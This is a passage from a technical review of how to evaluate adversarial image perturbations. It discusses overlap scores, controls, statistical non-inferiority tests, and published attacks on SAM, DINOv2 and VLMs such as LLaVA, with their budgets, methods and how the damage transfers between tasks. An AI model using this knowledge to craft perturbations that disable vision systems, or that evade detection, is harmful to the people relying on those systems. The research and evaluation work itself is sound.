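"Chance" is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were right or wrong independently of each other. For accuracies of 80% and 78%, it is 66.8%. An observed agreement of 90% gives a κ of 0.70. An observed agreement of 66.8% gives a κ of 0, which would mean that the answers to the perturbed images agreed with the clean ones no more than an unrelated model's answers would at the same accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues count only whether each answer is right, so a model that mistakes a van for a house in the clean image and for a tree in the perturbed one counts as consistent.

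The limits on agreement also apply to IoU. In this case, p is the overlap between the clean mask and the human-labelled one, and q is the overlap between the perturbed mask and the human-labelled one. The limits hold because 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so the distance between two masks is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Averages over the same set of masks obey the same limits, so readers can estimate a range for agreement from papers that report only correctness.

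### Controls: noise and compression

Ordinary edits give one baseline for an agreement score. A more basic control leaves the image unchanged and measures how often the model's answers differ between runs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studies a compressed text model, runs a similar control by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders and counting how many decisions change. This control matters even more for a VLM that samples its words from a probability distribution, since two answers about the same clean photograph may differ.

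The next control is random noise with the same perturbation budget, which separates the effect of the perturbation's size from that of its alignment with the model. Noise within the same budget can still vary in strength. Noise that moves every pixel value by exactly 8 steps up or down has a PSNR of about 30 decibels, while noise drawn uniformly from the range between −8 and 8 has about 35. Projected gradient descent moves many values to the limit or close to it, so uniform noise would be too weak a comparison. A stricter control shuffles the perturbation's own values among the pixels, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Metzen and colleagues note that networks are relatively robust to random noise, so predictions under this control will usually overlap heavily with the clean ones, and the perturbation's overlap will look low by comparison.

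Ordinary JPEG compression is the more informative comparison for photographs that people share, because most of them are compressed this way anyway. Results from video coding suggest that it can reduce agreement between predictions by a surprising amount. Fischer and colleagues compressed the 500 Cityscapes validation images with the reference encoder for VVC, a recent video standard. At the lightest setting they tried, the network's mean IoU with the human labels was almost the same as on the uncompressed images, but its mean IoU with its own output on those uncompressed images dropped by around 15 points. They suggest that an imperfect network reacts to small, noise-like differences, which were most of what compression introduced at that setting.

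A perturbation that leaves 85% agreement between a network's clean and perturbed predictions may have no more effect than nearly invisible compression. Fischer and colleagues tested one segmentation network this way and did not use JPEG, so evaluators can't treat a 15-point loss as a general allowance and have to measure the figure again for each model.

Their main experiment calculated how much data VVC saves over its predecessor HEVC at equal task performance, measuring performance once against human labels (correctness) and once against the network's own output on clean images (agreement). At ordinary compression levels, the two estimates of the saving differed by at most 0.7 percentage points for segmentation and detection. At very high image quality, they differed by 3.4 to 5.7 points. Images with small-budget perturbations fall in the high-quality range, where the two measures differ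 more, so a test of usability should preferably report both.

*On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) is a reasonable example of how to set up such a test. It uses the same measure, IoU, to score one segmentation model under 15 kinds of ordinary image corruption and four adversarial attacks, each at five strengths. The model returns several candidate masks for each click, and the evaluation keeps the one that best fits the human label. This inflates the scores, because a real user would have no way to pick out that mask.

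### Counting satisfied models

All of the scores so far describe one model. The person who perturbs or compresses an image often doesn't know which model will process it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Video Coding for Machines via Satisfied Machine Ratio Modeling*, propose to ask a large collection of models and count how many still give the same output:

satisfied machine ratio = models with a score of at least T / all models

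For image classifiers, the score is 1 if the model's first choice for the compressed image was also its first choice for the original. A looser version requires only that it was among the top three or top five for the original. For detectors, the score is the mAP of the detections in the compressed image, with the same detector's output on the original as the labels. The calculation discards clean detections with a confidence below 0.3, because detectors tend to return many doubtful boxes that would otherwise be used as labels. The ratio is the fraction of detectors that reach the threshold T, so it is 0.5 if 49 of 98 do.

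The collection of models has to be large because models respond differently to the same image. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues ran 12 classifiers on 10,000 pictures of objects at 20 levels of compression and recorded whether each classifier's original prediction stayed the same at each level. On average, two classifiers differed at about 4 of the 20 levels. Even ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which have the same design but different depths, differed at 3.8. The full study uses up to 72 classifiers and 98 detectors. Ratios from ten randomly chosen classifiers were off by 0.05 on average from those of all 72.

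Stronger compression sometimes raised the ratio. Zhang and colleagues had expected such irregularities in a single model but were surprised that they did not average out over dozens. Perturbations may behave the same way, so testing a single budget does not show that every smaller one does less harm.

Zhang and colleagues mention adversarial attacks and privacy as areas that could benefit from considering many models. Adapting the ratio only requires replacing the compressed image with the perturbed one, deleting the target from the clean detections, and excluding every model that helped compute the perturbation. The ratio would then estimate how an unknown model of the same type will perform on the perturbed image. It does not combine different tasks, and it counts a detector that just misses the threshold the same as one that finds nothing.

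### The same score as a measure of attack success

Much of the published data on overlap comes from papers that try to reduce it. Many of them attack the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which returns a mask for whatever object a user clicks on or draws a box around. *Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures IoU between the clean and perturbed masks, as a usability test would. IoU is 1 with no attack, and it fell to 0.05 after ten steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 8/255. This counts as a successful attack because the mask had almost disappeared.

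The same paper includes a closer measure of usability. When the attack targeted the mask for one click and the user clicked on another point, mean IoU was 0.42. The attack badly damaged SAM's masks for these other clicks, though less than its mask for the targeted click. Optimising the attack over 400 points lowered mean IoU to 0.10. A usability test would also have to separate clicks on the attacked object from clicks elsewhere.

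Four papers report overlap as mIoU, but a low score doesn't mean the same thing in each because they don't all use the same reference mask. *SAM Meets UAP* (2023) and *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) use the clean prediction, which the latter calls the "ground truth". *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) uses human labels, and reports a fall from 59.9% to 16.7% with a budget of only 1/255. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (2023) uses the mask that the attacker wants SAM to produce, so a high score means the attack succeeded.

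SAM3, the current version, also accepts a short noun phrase and looks for every matching object in a picture or video. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed a single perturbation with a budget of 10/255 to make SAM3 find nothing in any frame, with any prompt. They measure mean IoU with human labels and state that a lower value means a stronger attack. On videos with text prompts, mean IoU fell from 68.5% to 0.0% for SAM3, and from 70.2% to 4.6% on average over SAM3 and two related models. They also tested two ordinary corruptions, spatter and extra colour saturation, as a possible defence. At full strength, these lowered mean IoU on clean frames from about 70% to 40%, while attacked frames stayed below 15% at every strength. This comparison is a useful control because it shows that the perturbation does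 far more harm than a severe visible defect.

If correctness falls from 68.5% to 0, the perturbed masks can overlap the clean ones by at most 31.5%, so SAM3's output is useless whether judged by correctness or by agreement with the clean masks. Weaker attacks allow a wider range of agreement. For EfficientSAM3, a smaller related model, mean IoU on still images with box prompts fell from 71.0% to 59.4%. Agreement could then be anywhere between 30% and 88%, and only a direct comparison of the clean and perturbed masks would give the actual figure.

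## What do overlap scores miss, and how can a test make up for it?

Predictions on the clean and perturbed images can overlap almost completely even when the model no longer detects a pedestrian, mislabels a bus or misreads a road sign. Many of the remedies come from medical imaging, where a good average score doesn't make up for a missed tumour. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) drew on a consortium of 62 experts and lists 37 sources of error in scores for image analysis. A companion paper, *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), recommends which scores to use. Both papers compare a model's output with human labels, but most of the arithmetic is the same when the clean prediction replaces the labels.

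### Object size and edges

Suppose a perturbation moves a predicted box two pixels to the right. If the box is 10 by 10 pixels, the old and new boxes share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. For a 100 by 100 pixel box, the same shift gives 9,800/10,200, or 0.96. With a matching threshold of 0.75, the small object counts as lost and the large one as preserved.

The difference arises because an object's interior grows with the square of its width, while its outline grows only in proportion. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, give an example with two objects that people had outlined twice. The outlines differed by similar distances, but the IoU was 0.97 for a fridge and 0.81 for a wing with less than a hundredth of its area. Their remedy is to compare only the pixels near the edge of each mask:

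Boundary IoU = |A_edge ∩ B_edge| / |A_edge ∪ B_edge|

where A_edge contains the pixels of mask A that lie within d pixels of its outline. With a band five pixels wide, the large box has 1,900 edge pixels. After the shift, the two bands share 1,520 pixels and together cover 2,280, which gives 0.67. The small box lies entirely within its own band, so it also keeps its score of 0.67. Real objects don't come out quite so evenly (the fridge scores 0.87 and the wing still 0.81), but the gap is much smaller.

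The score depends on the width of the band. Cheng and colleagues chose a width at which two expert annotators' outlines usually score above 0.9 against each other, which is about 15 pixels in ordinary photographs. Comparing two predictions involves no annotators, so a reasonable substitute would be to widen the band until the prediction for a lightly compressed copy of the clean image scores 0.9 against the prediction for the clean image itself.

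Boundary IoU can also miss errors. When it compares a solid disc with a ring that has the same outer edge, it gives a perfect score if the ring is exactly as wide as the band of pixels it checks. Cheng and colleagues therefore take the lower of the ordinary IoU and Boundary IoU.

Adding a boundary score to an overlap score can reverse a conclusion about which objects a model outlines better. In one test, Mask R-CNN, a widely used model that outlines objects, was given the correct boxes so that only the outlines could be wrong. With ordinary IoU, its average precision was 45% for small objects and 66% for large ones. With the combined score, it was 45% for small objects and 26% for large ones. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend using both scores as a general rule, but if the objects are only a few pixels across, they advise treating the problem as detection and accepting a looser match. For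 the street photograph, that means checking the outlines of the nearby cars and counting the distant ones.

### A good average with a pedestrian missing

A high mean IoU doesn't rule out the loss of an entire object. Suppose a perturbation leaves nine of ten masks unchanged but makes the model miss the tenth object, a pedestrian that should have been unaffected. The mean IoU is 0.9, the same as if the perturbation had trimmed every mask to a score of 0.9. The evaluator can tell these cases apart by reporting the number of lost objects and the lowest score.

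Pooling pixels over a whole dataset makes the problem worse. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) shows a street photograph in which the front wheel of one car takes up about 600,000 pixels, and another in which a whole car takes up about 1,000. If a perturbation preserved that wheel and erased nine cars of 1,000 pixels each, the pooled IoU for cars would be 600,000/609,000, or about 0.99, while the average IoU over the ten objects would be 0.1.

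Wang and colleagues recommend computing IoU for each class in each image, or for each object where the labels separate individual objects, and also averaging only the lowest scores. They trained 15 segmentation networks, whose average IoU on the PASCAL Context dataset ranged from 46% to 60%, but every network scored 0 on the worst 1% of images for each class.

Those zeros come from clean images, and a perturbation cannot lower a score that is already 0. A test of correctness therefore has to rank images by how much their score fell. It also needs many images, because the worst 1% of 100 images is a single image.

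### Empty masks and large backgrounds

Suppose 10 of 100 photographs contain a bicycle, and a perturbation makes the model miss the bicycle in all 10. In the other 90, both bicycle masks are empty. The average IoU for bicycles is 0.90 if the evaluator scores each empty pair as 1, but 0 if empty pairs are left out.

When a network assigns each pixel to one of many classes, Wang and colleagues leave an image out of a class's score if the reference lacks that class, even if the model predicts it there. An invented bicycle still lowers the score of whatever class it covers. A model that looks for one thing at a time has no other class whose score would fall, so for its masks they score an invented object as 0. SAM3 needs this second rule because it searches for whatever phrase the user types. Reporting lost and invented objects as two separate counts is clearer still. Here, bicycles were lost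 in 10 of the 10 photographs that contained them and invented in 0 of the 90 that did not.

A large background also keeps pixel agreement high when the model loses a small object. Wang and colleagues recount that PASCAL VOC, an early segmentation competition, dealt with this in 2007 by averaging accuracy over the classes, but that average leaves out false positives. Suppose a photograph has 100,000 pixels, of which 2,000 show a cyclist and the rest show road. If the perturbation makes the model also label 2,000 road pixels as cyclist, accuracy is 100% for the cyclist and 98% for the road, a mean of 99%, while the cyclist's IoU is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5. The organisers switched to IoU the following year, in 2008.

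### Wrong labels and repeated mistakes

A detector may draw the same box around a bus in the clean and perturbed images but label it a lorry in the perturbed one. The boxes then have an IoU of 1 despite the different label. Matching only boxes of the same class counts this as one lost object and one invented object, which is too harsh for a user who only needs to know that something is there. A better test reports overlap and label agreement separately.

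Some wrong labels also do more harm than others. Suppose a detector finds 100 objects and the perturbation changes four labels. Label agreement is 96% whether four cars become vans or four stop signs become billboards. For errors of unequal severity, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend expected cost, which assigns a penalty to each kind of confusion and averages the penalties over all objects. If the penalty is 1 for labeling a car as a van and 20 for labeling a stop sign as a billboard, the expected costs are 0.04 and 0.80. The penalties have to be chosen, and the choice depends on what the image is for.

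Agreement also counts repeated mistakes as successes. If a detector misses the same 30 of 100 cars before and after the perturbation, its recall is 1 against its own clean output but 0.7 against human labels. A test can correct for this by labeling at least a sample by hand and sorting the answers into four groups: right both times, broken (right on the clean image only), repaired (right on the perturbed image only) and wrong both times.

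### What masks and boxes cannot show

Even if every mask in the street photograph stayed the same, a VLM might call the blue car red, read a speed limit of 30 as 80, or report that a man standing beside a bicycle is riding it. Masks and boxes give the position and class of objects, but these answers depend on colour, lettering and the relations between objects. Class masks can also give the wrong count, because two parked cars that touch form a single region. Maier-Hein and colleagues advise using a separate mask for each object in that case. Testing colour, lettering and relations requires questions with known answers, scored by type so that many easy questions about objects don't outweigh a few about text.

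Overlap scores also leave out the model's confidence. A detector might find a car with a confidence of 0.95 in the clean image and 0.55 in the perturbed one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two outputs are identical, but a driving system with a cut-off of 0.6 would miss the car in the perturbed image. For models that choose among fixed answers, *Sirius-Tiamat* measures the shift as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If the probabilities of three answers go from 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the shift is 0.40. The first answer is still the most likely, but only narrowly, so a slight further edit might change the model's choice.

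Stable confidence doesn't prove that a perturbed image is still usable either. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, note that a perturbation can change a model's prediction while its confidence and the measured similarity between image and text still look plausible. A test should therefore record confidence in addition to the model's answers, not instead of them.

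### Held-out models and tasks

To leave non-target tasks unaffected by a perturbation, people usually add a loss term that penalises changes in the output for those tasks. The optimisation then searches for an image that keeps one particular model's output the same. Testing that image on the same model mostly confirms that the search succeeded.

The result may not carry over to another model. Suppose one model's distance estimate depends on the sum of two pixel values, and another's depends on 1.2 times the first value plus 0.8 times the second. Raising the first value by 8 and lowering the second by 8 leaves the sum unchanged but raises the second model's total by 3.2. This is why Chen and colleagues' harmless perturbations were not harmless to other networks.

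Brachemi Meftah and colleagues perturb images to hide a private region from a VLM. Two of their measures of how well the rest of the image is preserved rely on that same VLM: one uses its image encoder, and the other compares the captions it writes for the clean and perturbed images. High scores on these measures are good evidence that the rest of the image is preserved for that VLM, but weak evidence that it is preserved for any other. They also report SSIM and LPIPS, which don't depend on the VLM but measure only visual similarity.

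The bias can also go the other way, so that a score from the attacked model understates how usable the images are for other models. This can happen if the loss has no term for non-target tasks, because the perturbation is fitted to the attacked model's weights and may degrade its outputs on those tasks more than any other model's. A held-out model is the better test in both cases. The test must also check whether the target output still changes, since a perturbation with no effect on a model trivially preserves all its outputs.

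Two VLMs that share a CLIP image encoder are hardly independent, even if their language models differ, so a held-out VLM should have a different encoder. The evaluator also must not tune the perturbation on the held-out model. If someone tries 20 equally good settings on it, each measured with a random error of about 0.8 points, the best will look about 1.5 points better than it really is.

Held-out tasks should differ in kind from the tasks in the loss. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) covers 75 vision models, 250 kinds and levels of image degradation, and three tasks. Results for detection and segmentation carried over well to each other but poorly to classification. The study doesn't establish that adversarial perturbations behave similarly, but if they do, detection will be an easy second test for a perturbation tuned to preserve segmentation, and classification, reading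 text or answering questions about colour would be harder tests.

### Resizing and recompression

People rarely share an image exactly as the optimiser produced it. Websites shrink it and save it again as a JPEG, and a VLM usually resizes it once more. These steps can weaken a perturbation but can also make it more damaging to non-target tasks.

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns, and rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the step is 10 and a pattern's strength in the clean image is 42, which rounds to 40. If the perturbation raises the strength to 44, it still rounds to 40 and the change disappears. If the perturbation raises it to 46, it rounds to 50, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 10. Resizing also removes some changes and keeps others. When software halves an image's width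 and height by averaging each square of four pixels, two changes of +8 and two of −8 cancel, while four changes of +8 raise the average by 8.

A perturbation may leave non-target tasks unharmed only because such changes offset each other, and compression can stop them from doing so. The test therefore needs four versions of each image. The accuracies below are invented to show the calculation.

| | Clean image | Perturbed image | Loss due to the perturbation |
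|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 90% | 89% | 1 point |
| After resizing and JPEG | 88% | 82% | 6 points |

In this example, a test on the original files would miss most of the damage. Comparing 90% with 82% would overstate the damage, because compression alone accounts for two points of the drop. The evaluator should choose several JPEG qualities and image sizes in advance and measure the target output at each, since compression may also have erased the perturbation's intended effect.

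Instability is a risk for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use several signals to detect adversarial images, including how stable a model's responses are under weak transformations. A caption that changes whenever someone resaves the file could reveal the attack even if the first caption looked normal.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show preservation

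A significance test checks whether the data rule out a loss of zero. If they don't, there may have been no loss, or the test may have been too small to detect one.

Each image gives a pair of results, so the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that the perturbation breaks or repairs. Suppose that in a test on 100 images the perturbation breaks six answers and repairs two. If breaks and repairs were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a less cautious version of the test, which gives 18%. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. But the net loss is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 9.5, so this evidence is not enough to call the images preserved.

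Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the claim rested on a test that had merely failed to find a difference.

A larger test can find a significant loss and still not show whether it is small enough. Here are the results of an imagined test on 1,000 images, with one question about each:

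| | Right on perturbed image | Wrong on perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean image | 760 | 40 |
| Wrong on clean image | 20 | 180 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. With b broken and r repaired answers among n images,

loss = (b − r) / n

standard error = √( [ (b + r)/n − loss² ] / n )

*Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* provides the variance formula, which gives a standard error of 0.77 points and a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so the perturbation does some harm. But it includes 3, so the test has not shown that the loss is under 3 points.

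If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the 80% and the 78% as results from two separate sets of images, the interval would run from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 5.6, and the evaluator would report a real loss as "no significant difference".

The appropriate method is a non-inferiority test. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and the test then starts from the assumption that the loss is at least that large. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, write this for a performance difference d and a margin Δ as

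H₀: d ≤ −Δ  against  H₁: d > −Δ

Whoever claims that the image is still usable now has to show it, and a small test makes the claim harder to support rather than easier. The European Medicines Agency recommends that drug trials fix the margin in the protocol and then check that the whole 95% interval lies on the acceptable side of it. In the example, the perturbation fails with a margin of 3 points and passes with a margin of 4, so a researcher could be tempted to choose the margin after seeing the results. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers of medical images, uses a margin of 3 points fixed before the main analysis. It also reports the smallest margin that would have passed, so readers can apply their own standard.

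Justifying a margin is harder than stating one. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found that 98% specified a margin but only 45% justified it. For photographs, the loss from ordinary JPEG compression is a sensible starting point. If compression lowers the model's score by one point, a margin of three points allows the perturbation to lower it by three times as much, and whoever sets that margin should explain why this is acceptable.

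The number of images needed depends heavily on how close the true loss is to the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* gives a planning formula for a true difference of zero, which extends to other values:

n = [ (z₁ + z₂) · s / (margin − true loss) ]²

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For a 95% interval and an 80% chance of passing, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If 6% of the answers switch between right and wrong and the margin is 3 points, the test needs about 520 images when the true loss is zero and about 4,700 when it is 2 points.

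These figures assume one question per image. Ten questions about each of 100 photographs also give 1,000 answers, but a perturbation that garbles one photograph may make all ten answers wrong. Hong and colleagues show that ignoring such clusters makes intervals too narrow. If the differences within a photograph had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, and the interval of 0.5 to 3.5 would widen to between −0.9 and 4.9. The simplest remedy is to calculate the standard error from the net loss for each photograph. Frames from the same video need the same treatment.

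A non-inferiority test of accuracy also doesn't measure how many answers changed. In the example, 6% of answers switched between right and wrong, three times the net loss. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* therefore recommends reporting the total number of switches beside the net loss, along with the margin, the paired test, the sample size that test required and the individual results. An audit of 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original found none with a numerical margin declared in advance. The paper deals with text models, but its recommendation isn't specific to text.

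### Would one usability score be enough?

A single score is practical because the owner of a photograph can't weigh up twenty results before posting it. *ML-CLIPSim* (2026) proposes such a score for general image quality, learned from how consistently several models respond to an image. The score is differentiable, so it could also be included in the loss used to optimize a perturbation. There is some evidence that separate scores would often agree anyway, at least within one task. When Wang and colleagues ranked their 15 networks by several versions of mean IoU, the order hardly changed.

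Requiring a pass on every task also makes a harmless perturbation more likely to fail. If each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of showing that the perturbation is harmless, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. A combined score avoids this problem, as would larger tests.

The argument against combining scores across tasks is that the result depends on weights that suit some users and not others. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.95 for detection, 0.95 for segmentation and 0.35 for reading text, while another scores 0.75 for all three. Both average 0.75, but the first is better for counting cars and close to useless for reading street signs. Maier-Hein and colleagues conclude that a single metric typically cannot cover the requirements of a real problem. They recommend using several metrics from different families, and choosing metrics separately for each question asked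 of the same data. The poor transfer from detection and segmentation to classification also supports reporting a separate score for each task.

A single score is adequate for discarding bad perturbations quickly or comparing many candidates, provided that the final check uses other models and measures. A claim that an image remains usable needs more than a single score. The evaluator should name the tasks, set a margin for each and report the worst result alongside the average. In the example, the average does not distinguish the two perturbations, but their worst results are 0.35 and 0.75.

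## Do attacks aimed at one task spoil the others?

An attack aimed at one task usually damages others that use the same image encoder. Tasks that use a different encoder are often unaffected.

### Shared features, separate heads

Many vision systems combine one large image encoder with several small heads, each of which turns the encoder's features (embeddings) into the answer for one task. Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which divide the image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide. They produce a set of features for each patch, called a patch token, and one class token for the whole image. A segmentation head needs the patch tokens because they record what appears in each part of the image.

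Suppose an encoder produces two features, and a clean photograph gives (3, 3). One head outputs "car" if the first feature is positive, and another outputs "daylight" if the second is. An attack on the first head might move the features to (−1, 3), which changes "car" and leaves "daylight" alone. An attack on the features themselves pushes them as far as possible from their starting point, regardless of the heads, perhaps to (−3, −3), which changes both outputs. Real attacks on a single head are rarely this selective, because the attacker can only change pixels, and a pixel change that moves one feature usually moves others too.

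Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, compare the two kinds of attack directly. Their feature attack minimises

cos( f(x+δ) − μ, f(x) − μ )

where f is the encoder and μ is the average of its features over a set of training images. They subtract μ because some encoders' features all lie well away from zero, so even unrelated images would have a high cosine similarity. The idea is older: Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, credit a method called EmbedAttack as the first attack of this kind on vision transformers.

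### Classification and segmentation on one encoder

Pulfer and colleagues used two sizes of DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained without human labels. They kept the encoder fixed and trained one head for classification and another for segmentation on PASCAL VOC. The attacks used 50 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The target PSNR was 40 decibels, a typical change of about 2.5 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. The scores below are accuracy for classification and mean IoU for segmentation.

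| Attack aimed at | Classification, small encoder | Segmentation, small encoder | Classification, larger encoder | Segmentation, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 96.3% | 81.4% | 97.0% | 80.8% |
| Classification | 0.0% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2% | 43.9% | 8.9% |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2% | 11.8% | 23.5% |
| Patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
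| Class and patch tokens | 2.0% | 13.3% | 2.1% | 11.8% |

In experiments by Pulfer and colleagues, an attack on classification reduced segmentation performance almost as much as a dedicated segmentation attack did. The drop was 85% as large on the small encoder and 93% as large on the larger one. On the larger encoder, the classification attack even harmed segmentation more than the attack on the class token, which was supposed to be more general. The segmentation attack did less damage to classification, which stayed correct on more than 40% of images. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks on a single task transfer poorly to other tasks and attacks on features transfer well, but the classification attack doesn't fit that conclusion.

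The design of the heads may explain part of this asymmetry. In later experiments with other encoders, Pulfer and colleagues fed the segmentation head the class token alongside every patch token. If they did the same here, an attack that corrupts the class token would corrupt part of the segmentation head's input at every position.

Even the milder result leaves little usable performance. Classification accuracy fell from 96.3% on clean images to 40.6% on perturbed ones, so the classifier gave the same answer to both versions of at most 44% of the images. Ordinary edits did far less damage. JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered the small encoder's classification accuracy by half a point and its segmentation score by 0.2 points. Shrinking the images to 98 by 98 pixels was among the worst edits for segmentation, but it still left classification at 88.5% and segmentation at 61.3%.

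Small differences between rows are less reliable. Pulfer and colleagues report the segmentation score after the segmentation attack as 9.2% in one place and 11.8% in another, for what they describe as the same setup.

### Captions and questions on one VLM

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison in *VEAttack* for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM with a CLIP encoder. They attacked one task at a time, using an automatically tuned version of projected gradient descent with a budget of 4/255, then tested the perturbed images on the other tasks. CIDEr scores a caption by the phrases it shares with human-written captions, giving more weight to rare phrases, and scores can exceed 100. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and OK-VQA contains questions that also require outside knowledge.

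| Attack aimed at | Captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy | OK-VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 115.5 | 74.5% | 58.9% |
| Captions | 13.1 | 45.9% | 25.7% |
| VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3% | 41.7% |
| OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3% | 14.6% |
| Encoder features (VEAttack) | 7.1 | 38.4% | 21.9% |

Mei and colleagues present the middle three rows as evidence that ordinary attacks transfer badly between tasks. But the same rows suggest that these attacks still make images much less usable for other tasks. The caption attack removed 38% of the accuracy on VQAv2 and 56% on OK-VQA, most of the loss caused by the attack on the encoder (48% and 63%).

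An attack on either of the two sets of questions removed less than 30% of the accuracy on the other set, but it removed 49% or 62% of the caption score. This is probably because each attack targets the answer to a particular question, so the features needed for a different question can survive. A caption has to name the main contents of the picture, so an attack that spoils it will probably also spoil many answers.

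VEAttack needs only the image encoder. It minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed patch tokens, with no access to the language model, the question or the correct answer. Mei and colleagues report that it lowers captioning scores by 94.5% and visual question answering accuracy by 75.7%. Both figures are relative falls in an average over three VLMs (OpenFlamingo-9B and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5), with a budget of 4/255, 100 steps and 500 images. For captioning, CIDEr on COCO fell from 104.8 to 5.8. For question answering, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 8.1% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs and was already hard for these models. On VQAv2, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 36.3%, a relative loss of 45.2%, so the 75.7% figure doesn't describe question answering in general.

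The choice of token mattered more here than in the DINOv2 experiment. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the CIDEr score was 25.5 after an attack on the class token alone and 7.1 after an attack on the patch tokens. LLaVA passes the patch tokens to its language model, so damage to the class token affects the answer only indirectly.

Mei and colleagues found that attacks damaged answers less than captions, and they suggest that the VLM relies more on the prompt's words when it answers a question. They measured more attention to those words in question answering than in captioning (0.47 against 0.35) and slightly less to the image (0.08 against 0.10). This reliance may contribute, but guessing is a simpler explanation for part of the gap. A VLM with useless image features can still answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, but has no similar chance of producing a correct caption.

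Pulfer and colleagues attacked the features of the image encoder in PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, again at 40 decibels. The model's CIDEr score for captioning fell from 131.4 to 16.4, and its question-answering accuracy on VQAv2 also fell.

| Type of question | Clean | Perturbed | Share of clean accuracy left | Share left after allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 95.9% | 76.0% | 79% | 57% |
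| Number | 72.5% | 38.7% | 53% | 53% |
| Other | 76.9% | 41.6% | 54% | 54% |

The last column subtracts 50 points from both yes-or-no scores and leaves the others unchanged. After this subtraction, the yes-or-no questions' apparent resistance to the attack almost disappears. It also disappears at the stronger and weaker perturbations tested, where the three shares differ by at most about four points.

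Some attacks on retrieval leave captions mostly intact. Silva and colleagues tested SGA and Co-Attack, two methods for disrupting retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. When these methods changed only the image, with a budget of 2/255, CLIP failed to rank a correct caption first for 97% of COCO images under SGA and 95% under Co-Attack. With a budget of 8/255, captions from BLIP-2, another VLM, kept 68% of their clean CIDEr score under SGA and 76% under Co-Attack. Silva and colleagues' own attack on the encoder left less than 6%. The retrieval and caption tests used CLIP encoders of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference between the two tasks.

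### What happens when the encoder changes

Perturbations that ruin a task with one encoder can leave the same task almost unaffected with another. Mei and colleagues computed perturbations on the ordinary CLIP encoder with a budget of 8/255, which cut LLaVA's CIDEr captioning score from 115.5 to 3.7. When LLaVA instead used FARE, a version of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to resist perturbations, the same attack lowered the score only from 102.4 to 100.4.

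Perturbations did more damage in the reverse direction. Those computed on FARE reduced the score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP to 38.7. At a budget of 16/255, they also reduced the score of MiniGPT-4, a VLM with a different encoder, from 96.7 to 8.9. Mei and colleagues suggest that a resistant encoder forces the optimisation to make deeper changes to the features, which also harm other encoders. An attacker who uses a resistant encoder as the surrogate to improve transfer should therefore expect more unintended damage too.

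Enough retraining of an encoder also stops attacks on the original version from carrying over. Pulfer and colleagues trained DINOv2 further on ImageNet classification and tested it on perturbations computed from the features of the public version. The classifier was right on 92.4% of the perturbed images when they updated all the weights, but on only 10.4% when they used LoRA, which uses less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them.

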